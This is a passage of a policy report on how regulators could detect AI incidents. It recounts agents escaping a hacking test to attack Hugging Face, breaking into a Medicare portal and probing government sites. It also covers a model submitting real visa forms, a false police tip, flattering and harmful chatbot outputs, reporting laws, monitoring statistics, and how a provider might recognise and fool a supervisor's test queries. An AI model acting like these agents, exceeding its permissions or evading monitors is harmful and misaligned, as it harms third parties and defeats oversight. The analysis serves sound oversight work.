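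- **19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m.** The agent tries to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and fails. It turns to the Medicare portal and breaks in.
- **By 12 August.** OpenAI's security team documents the break-in.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.** OpenAI emails the public inbox at Services Australia.
- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.** The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email during its "daily sweep" of the inbox.
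- **14 September.** After the weekend, the team begins to check whether the weakness is real. Analysts in its security centre, which operates around the clock, continue overnight.
- **15 September.** The team confirms the weakness, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate.
- **19 September.** The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the break-in.
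- **22 September.** Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time.

OpenAI sent the email at 9.42 a.m. San Francisco time, which was the middle of the night in Canberra. If staff check an inbox once a day, an email should wait no longer than about 24 hours. This one waited 35 and a half hours, so the team either overlooked it on the first day or left an unusually long gap between checks. The agency had people on duty all night, but they evidently weren't watching the inbox.

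The published timeline records no alarm from the security centre in June. It first mentions the centre on 14 September, when its analysts were checking what OpenAI had already reported. The web server may still have logged the agent's requests, but one small test file is much harder to notice than the copying of millions of patient records.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon has an interest in stressing the value of OpenAI's disclosure, but nothing in the published timeline contradicts him.

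He also explained that OpenAI had delayed the email because it wanted to understand the facts first. But Services Australia could have begun its own checks knowing only which page was affected. By the time OpenAI wrote, other attackers had been able to exploit the weakness for at least 11 weeks.

### A company that caught the agents itself

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because another organisation had already caught OpenAI's agents. In July, several OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began on the 8th and peaked between the 11th and 13th, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

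Hugging Face discovered the attack with its own software. The company's systems produce many security alerts, most of them harmless, and a language model helps to pick out the real ones. Several alerts together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery to "earlier this week", so discovery took between five and eight days. By then the company had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

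Hugging Face's staff recovered a log of more than 17,000 actions and concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible, though they couldn't tell which model it used. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an internal OpenAI tool flagged unusual activity. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly the next day.

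OpenAI (2026) said in that announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team may have discovered the link to OpenAI's own models, but the internal alert came three days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, and the company has since admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

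Neither company could have solved the case as quickly alone. Hugging Face saw the attack but couldn't identify the attacker. The records that could do so were at OpenAI, which didn't look at them in time. Police who relied on Hugging Face's log couldn't have identified the attacker from it either, and they would have had to work out which AI companies to ask.

The attack prompted OpenAI to search its older records, where it found the Medicare break-in. By October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised chips to examine around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. Some of these organisations may have already noticed something, but OpenAI could search for all the incidents because it had kept records of what its agents did.

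Anthropic has also seen its agents hack other organisations' websites. It told the same inquiry that it had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. An outside supervisor has no comparable records to check that answer against.

### Evidence in public web records

Some of the agents' activity was publicly visible because they had sent requests through two services that keep public records: urlquery.net, which checks web addresses for security problems, and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Transluce, an AI research organisation, searched those records with researchers from several other organisations.

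*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from AI agents. It traces the activity back to at least 6 March 2026, two months before previously known cases, and presents weaker evidence from November 2025. In May and June, agents tried and failed to hack into three data sites: the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which the Medicare agent had also approached.

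None of the tasks seems to have been related to hacking. The agents were looking for statistics and tried to break in when ordinary requests didn't work. Transluce published these findings on 23 September, the day the Australian Prime Minister announced that OpenAI's agents had entered government websites. By then, the record of the attempt on the health institute had been public for about three months.

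A week later the researchers reported similar activity in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). They found that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, an average of more than two a second. The requests included a crude hacking attempt, which failed. Agents had also probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and the SEC. The researchers found no sign that the agents had obtained any non-public information.

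Their evidence on who was responsible is circumstantial but fairly detailed. The requests to the Department of Education matched a question in a public test of how well AI agents search the web. The question asked which of four states had the most school counsellors per pupil reported as a victim of racial harassment. More than 10,000 requests also contained a label beginning with "oai", which could stand for OpenAI.

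The researchers found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, 13 of which looked like attempted attacks. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers were more cautious in this case and did not confidently attribute the requests to the company. Even a complete record of an incident can leave it unclear which company was responsible.

Transluce informed the Department of Education on 25 September, 100 days after the requests. The department replied that it had seen no effect on its services, which leaves open whether its staff noticed the traffic in June. Staff who checked the logs would have seen requests from a Portuguese archive rather than from an AI company, so they might have dismissed them as excessive traffic from an archiving program.

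The table shows how long the four best-documented cases took to reach the authorities. For the cases that Transluce found, it uses the dates when Transluce informed the agency or published its findings, so the researchers must have discovered these cases somewhat earlier.

| Incident | Began in 2026 | First known to have noticed | Authorities informed or findings published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 11 September (84 days) |
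| Hugging Face | 8 July | Hugging Face, between 13 and 16 July | By 16 July (at most 8 days) |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Transluce, by 25 September | 25 September (100 days) |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May | Transluce, by 30 September | 30 September (125 days) |

Hugging Face was by far the fastest, and it is the only victim in the table known to have noticed the activity itself. It may have better monitoring than the public agencies, but it also had more chances to notice something. Hundreds of agents spent days inside its systems and stole credentials, whereas the attempts on the American and Canadian sites failed and the Medicare agent left few traces.

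### Failures that users noticed

Most of the cases above involve agents that a company was training or testing. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the Australian incidents the same way. When a product is on the market, millions of people see its answers and can notice a fault within hours, if they recognise it as one.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the usual test results looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Measuring user satisfaction is a poor way to detect flattery because many people enjoy being flattered.

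Users then posted examples online, including one in which ChatGPT praised somebody for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. The company later said it had not tested specifically for this kind of flattery before the release. The public noticed the problem much faster than a regulator could have handled a formal complaint, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a great many conversations took place in those three days.

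Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a more obvious harm. Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking it to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the resulting images publicly. Women found altered pictures of themselves, and journalists reported on the pictures. Ofcom learned of the images from other people. It contacted X on 5 January 2026, citing the journalists' reports, and opened a formal investigation a week later.

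The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of Grok's images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. At a constant rate, that would be about 270,000 a day, or 1.9 million in the week before Ofcom contacted X, though the rate surely varied. Because the images were public, a regulator could have taken a similar sample on the first day.

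Private conversations are much harder to notice from outside. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the lawsuit they filed that August, OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but the company did not intervene. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

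If the parents' account is right, the company's monitoring system detected the danger while the boy was still alive, and nobody acted on the alerts. The alerts would then resemble the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff didn't read. In September, after newspapers around the world had covered the case, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots and children.

### Has a regulator's own instrument come first?

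No regulator discovered the problem with its own instrument in any of these cases. Regulators sometimes keep investigations confidential, so they may have made discoveries that aren't public. But they would have good reason to publicise such a discovery, if only to show that their monitoring is worth the money.

One government body has come close to discovering an AI incident. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards institute NIST, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and found two security weaknesses that the company had missed. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving the report, and the discovery may have prevented an incident. However, the center is not a regulator, and it tested the product with OpenAI's cooperation. It found a way the agent could fail, rather than harm that a system in use had already caused.

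A school district in Austin, Texas, came closer to detecting a misbehaving AI system in operation. Its buses carry cameras that record drivers who illegally pass while children are getting on or off. By late November 2025, the district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year by driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google. At least five occurred after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

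The cameras worked well because the rule was clear and the taxis were easy to identify. The district wanted to fine human drivers, not monitor AI, but its cameras also recorded the taxis breaking the same rule.

Unlike a school district, NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, can order a recall. It learned of the problem from a news report about a Waymo taxi that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and opened an investigation in October. At the time, a school district 1,300 kilometres from Atlanta was recording the same problem on its own cameras. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles in December.

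## What can AI supervisors see today?

Supervisors that deal mainly with AI are in much the same position as NHTSA. Several can question a company in detail once they know of an incident, but few can detect one themselves. For each supervisor, the table shows what companies must report, what the supervisor may demand, and what it can observe without a report.

| Supervisor | Companies must report | It may demand | It can observe by itself |
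|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Documents, answers and access to models | How a model behaves in the Office's own tests |
| National authorities in the EU | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Documents, data sets and sometimes source code | How a product behaves when an inspector tries it |
| California | "Critical safety incidents" | Little beyond the report | Only what is public |
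| US Federal Trade Commission | No AI incidents | Documents and testimony | Whatever an ordinary customer can see |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Nothing | How models behave in its tests, and public data about agents |

### Europe leaves the monitoring to providers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor such a system for as long as it is in use. The provider writes a monitoring plan, then collects and analyses data on the system's performance, some of it from the organisations that use the system. The authority can ask for the plan and the results, but unlike FINRA, it doesn't receive the underlying data every day.

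If there is a serious incident, the provider has to report it under Article 73. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
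- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies have criticised these terms as vague. Lawyers could argue, for instance, about whether a power cut is "irreversible" if engineers end it the same evening. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft of its guidance on these reports, notes that the Act does not require incidents to be reported if they are not serious.

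The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure or infringed people's rights in several countries. An organisation that uses the system must tell the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

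Suppose a program that prioritizes emergency calls ranks a heart attack below a sprained ankle, and the patient dies. A dispatcher notices the error on Monday, and the control room tells the provider on Tuesday. The provider has until Friday of the following week to tell the authority, and other control rooms may be using the same program in the meantime. If the dispatcher assumes that a colleague made the mistake, the authority may never hear about the program's error.

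With AI agents, it is often harder to see that the software was at fault. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that providers have to report a serious incident only if they can establish a causal link to their system. An agent's mistake may come from its model, another company's tool, or the way a customer set up the agent.

Many agents will fall outside these rules because the Act's high-risk categories depend mainly on what a system is for. A general-purpose office assistant is not automatically high-risk, even if somebody uses it for a risky task. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

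National authorities can't yet rely on any of these reports. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

### A radio regulator takes on AI

In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur traces radio interference and removes faulty devices from shops. According to the agency's *Market surveillance*, market surveillance authorities under the AI Act check samples of AI products and their documents, follow up complaints, and use them to plan further inspections. The agency is responsible for AI in radio equipment because it already supervises that equipment. It also expects to coordinate supervision in fields such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, which have no existing structure for checking products.

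For a Wi-Fi baby monitor that uses AI to recognise crying, the agency could measure the radio signal and examine the AI's documentation in one inspection. But it has no equivalent for AI of the receiver network that lets it detect radio transmitters for itself. Its description of the job mentions no continuous data feed and no automatic comparison of AI systems with a register. The agency would rely on samples and complaints, as it already does for part of its radio work.

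National authorities will have strong powers once they choose a product to inspect. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists remote monitoring and access to documentation, data sets and source code. Authorities can access source code only when documents and tests are not enough. They can also demand corrections and impose penalties.

EU product law also allows inspectors to obtain samples under a false identity, and the AI Act lets them use this power remotely. An inspector could therefore open an account with a chatbot company as an ordinary customer. The company would then find it harder to give her a version that behaves better than the one its customers use, the way Volkswagen's software made its cars pollute less during official tests. She would still see only her own conversations.

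The Commission calls complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement. It also says, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), that enforcement depends on governments giving national authorities adequate resources. An authority with three AI specialists would have the same legal powers as one with a hundred.

### What reaches the AI Office

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It also enforces rules for some products built on them, including chatbots whose provider made the underlying model. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

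A voluntary code of practice fills the gap. It gives providers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, a provider must report what it knows and record what is still missing. Its report should also cover patterns from its monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 providers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

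The AI Office also receives information before anything goes wrong. Providers must notify it when they expect a model in training to reach the level at which the stricter rules apply. Those that follow the code also submit a plan for managing the risks and, around the model's release, a report on their tests and safeguards. The Office can learn from these documents which dangers the provider expected. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had given its agent an ordinary research task, so these documents would probably have contained little about that break-in.

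The Office has also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on somebody else's model. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before it gained its full powers. The panel may notice a danger in published research or in its members' own experiments, but membership doesn't let the experts see in real time how people use a model.

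### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A lawyer quoted by The Next Web said the Office can fine a company just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Before August, the Office had to rely more on cooperation. For example, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

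An evaluation lets the Office observe a model directly. Its staff could, for example, give an agent a research task and see whether it tries to break into a website when ordinary requests fail. But this would only show what the model does in a test. The Office needs the company's records to find out what other copies of the model did on the internet in June.

The Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, took this information from a reply to a member of the European Parliament. If OpenAI handed over the 50 petabytes of agent records it has been searching, the safety unit would have more than a petabyte per person. In 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing AI risks.

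The first real use of the new powers followed the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents. The Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

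*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The AI Office had to ask the companies under investigation for the number of incidents, whereas a spectrum authority can count the unlicensed signals that its own receivers pick up.

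The same newsletter summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, the Office can punish a misleading answer only if somebody else shows it is misleading.

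No formal case had begun by early December. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales.

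### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and caused no obvious serious harm to property. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but warns that the duty may not cover future incidents.

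A second dispute concerns an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think it protects both companies, because the attacks happened during tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could instead treat the attacks as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to describe the attack as testing before release.

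This uncertainty already affects what the Office hears. In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software collection, in May. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. OpenAI also had not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

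Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. This would fit the three cases, since the Hugging Face case was by far the most serious. A narrow reading lets the provider decide which events the regulator gets to judge.

### Injuries or a billion dollars

American companies face a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term in the same way. There are four categories:

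- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, for example by killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

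Suppose an agent escapes from a test and destroys a bank's records, at a cost of $900 million. If nobody is hurt and the agent didn't deceive its developer, the developer may not have to report the incident to the state.

The Hugging Face attack could fall only into the fourth category, whose conditions Arnold and Llerena go through. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, which might count as deception, but they may have used every available method without hiding anything. The test was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The hardest condition to meet is the increased catastrophic risk, because the attack did limited financial damage and hurt nobody. California officials said the attack did not reach the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*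 by GovAI, a research organisation that studies how governments should deal with AI.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company often has to investigate before it knows whether an event involved deception or an increased risk. The state therefore receives a report only after the company has answered the questions the report was supposed to raise. Even then, the law requires little more than the date and a short summary. Developers must also summarise for California how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Arnold and Llerena criticise limits in some state laws on sharing such information, which could keep a state from passing a warning to federal national security officials.

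| Rules | In force | Time to report after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | From December 2027 | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU code of practice, most capable models | Now | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California | Now | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York and Illinois | From 2027 | 72 hours |

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the case had been reportable, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August and a 15-day limit by 27 August. OpenAI did not write to Services Australia until 10 September.

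### What Washington asks for

The White House asks developers to report far more than California does. In October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. But Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out, so compliance seems to depend on political pressure and the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

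The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies (NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the controls set by its operator. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident is a "control near-miss". Companies can report both incidents and near-misses to the three agencies.

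An incident involving one of Anthropic's models shows how much wider the federal definition is than the states'. While practising with a copy of a government form, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. California would not require a report, because nobody was hurt and there was no sign of a catastrophic risk. The federal definition probably covers the incident, because the model left the practice environment on its own.

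An event doesn't count as a control incident if the main cause was an outsider's instruction, such as a command hidden on a web page the agent was reading. Determining whether that was the cause requires a record of what the agent read and did. Under the guidance, which isn't legally binding, companies should therefore preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and find the root cause before restarting a system.

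The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to provide information. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency is using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Its 2025 inquiry into chatbots and children also covered how companies test and monitor their products.

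A subpoena can produce internal emails and records that no company would include in a two-page incident report. But the FTC has to know whom to ask and roughly what to ask about. By the time it confirmed the subpoenas, both companies had already disclosed attacks by their agents. Its legal power also covers some incidents more clearly than others. If a company calls a chatbot safe for children and hides evidence that it isn't, customers have a straightforward complaint about deception. If an agent attacks another company during an internal test, the FTC would first have to explain which consumers the developer treated unfairly.

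### Institutes without regulatory powers

Some governments have set up institutes that study AI systems but can't give companies orders. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British science ministry and tests advanced models before and after their release. In 2025 the government set aside about £240 million for it over several years. The institute employs experienced AI researchers and can run demanding tests, but companies choose whether to give it access. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found two weaknesses in ChatGPT agent, works similarly.

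The British institute has also shown that a government can learn something about agents without asking their developers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 tools from public software collections. These tools are small programs that let an agent read a database, edit a file or send a payment, for example. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the agent, rather than only reading or analysing information, rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

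If tools for making payments suddenly became popular, a financial supervisor could use this method to notice the trend early and ask banks about it. She would not see an agent pay the wrong person, because downloads don't record what happens when someone runs a tool. The method also misses tools that companies build for themselves and never publish.

Australia has an AI Safety Institute too, but OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in went to another agency. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Australian law already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyberattacks within 12 hours, but this duty falls on the organisation under attack, and the 12 hours start only once it notices the intrusion.

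### China's rules

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This requirement applies to what the system says or shows, so it might not cover an agent that quietly breaks into a website. Separate cybersecurity rules require network operators to report larger incidents within hours, but like Australia's, they depend on the victim noticing the incident.

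Chinese officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the country's internet regulator was putting large sets of questions to companies' models as part of a compulsory review. This lets the regulator observe a model's behaviour directly, which European national authorities won't routinely be able to do. But the testing was designed to enforce censorship as well as safety, and much of it concerned politically sensitive answers. A model that avoids every forbidden political subject could still give dangerous medical advice.

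### How GovAI would change the reports

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, so GovAI concludes that the rules have important gaps. It wants them to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under such rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents without first working out whether a catastrophe had become more likely.

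A lower threshold would also produce many more reports. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and a supervisor with 40 specialists could not investigate each one thoroughly. To limit the work, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a brief notice at first and the details later, and combine less urgent events in periodic reports. This seems workable if the first notice names the affected organisation, so that someone can warn it straight away.

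Another objection is that, as Hoefer notes, a candid report may give prosecutors and people suing the company evidence of exactly what its engineers knew and when. GovAI therefore proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early, much as American pilots receive some protection when they report near misses. It is hard to decide how far this protection should go, because a company that could avoid all penalties by reporting an incident would have less reason to prevent it.

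GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. The EU doesn't require them, and the investigations that followed some recent incidents were voluntary and limited in scope. Under its proposal, developers would have to fix the faults, show that they had done so, and share what they learned with competitors. GovAI also proposes more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions and rules about which data developers must keep. With better attribution, Hugging Face might have contacted OpenAI the same day.

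Even a much better reporting law can't make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the delay only by days.

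## Which instruments could watch AI systems from outside the company?

A supervisor can look for some incidents without a company's records or consent, and without waiting for the company to notice them. Its staff can question a public chatbot, open accounts for invented users, set up decoy servers to attract hackers, and search the news.

### Asking the same questions every night

With scheduled test queries, a supervisor sends a live AI system the same set of questions or tasks at regular intervals to measure how often it gives a harmful answer. For example, one program could send a medical chatbot 1,000 descriptions of symptoms every night, and another could check whether the chatbot tells people with signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance.

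The number of queries determines how rare a fault they can reveal. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time. The chance that one answer is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n answers in a row are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the fault occurs once in 10,000 answers, 1,000 queries have only a 9.5% chance of revealing it. To raise the chance to 95%, the supervisor needs enough queries for (1 − p)^n to fall to 0.05, which means n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

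n ≈ 3 ÷ p

If a supervisor sends a chatbot about 30,000 queries and every answer is harmless, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below one in 10,000. But a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day could still give almost 1,000 dangerous answers in that time.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. At those prices, a 200-token question with a 500-token answer costs about two thirds of a cent.

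| Rate of the fault | Queries for a 95% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $198 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $19,800 |

With a model ten times as expensive, 30,000 queries would cost about $2,000, which most public authorities could afford. Tests of AI agents cost more because one task can involve hundreds of steps. At $1 per task, 30,000 tasks would cost $30,000.

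Checking the answers may cost more than the queries. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the 30,000 will include about three. If the checking program also flags 1% of the harmless answers, staff have to read about 300 answers to find those three.

The formula works only if the test resembles real use. If a chatbot encourages self-harm only after 50 messages about loneliness, no number of single-question tests will reveal the problem.

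### Noticing that a model has changed

A supervisor that repeats a test can also see whether a system has become worse. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954, detects small but lasting changes by adding them up over several days.

Suppose the nightly 1,000 queries normally produce ten bad answers, and the supervisor wants to notice a rise to 20. The program uses the midpoint, 15, as a reference value:

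new total = old total + bad answers − 15

If the result is negative, the program sets the total back to zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 10. In this example, the company updates its model before Wednesday's test:

| Day | Bad answers | Difference from 15 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | −3 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 9 | −6 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 17 | +2 | 2 |
| Thursday | 21 | +6 | 8 |
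| Friday | 19 | +4 | 12 (alarm) |

An alarm that required more than 21 bad answers in one night would have missed the change. With a threshold of 5 instead of 10, the chart would have raised the alarm on Thursday, but ordinary fluctuations would also trigger it more often.

AI models can change while they are in public use. In 2023 the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. The March version answered 84% correctly and the June version 51%. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so users could at least tell that the model had changed. DailyBench later tested five models four times a day, but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

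Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect unannounced changes. Their program sends a model the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the program compares their averages over consecutive 24-hour periods. Checking one model every hour for a year costs $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

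They checked 189 models from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models they followed. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details.

A supervisor could use such an alert to decide when to run the 30,000 queries, but the alert doesn't show whether the model has become more dangerous, since new hardware can also shift the probabilities. Only 23% of the models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, revealed their probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. The method searches for prompts that get a different response after even a slight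 change to the model, and it costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-based method.

### When the system recognises the test

A provider that wanted to hide a change could watch for a customer sending "x" every hour and keep running the old model for them. Chauvin and colleagues think that being caught doing this would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. But Volkswagen took a similar risk with its diesel cars and kept the secret for almost seven years.

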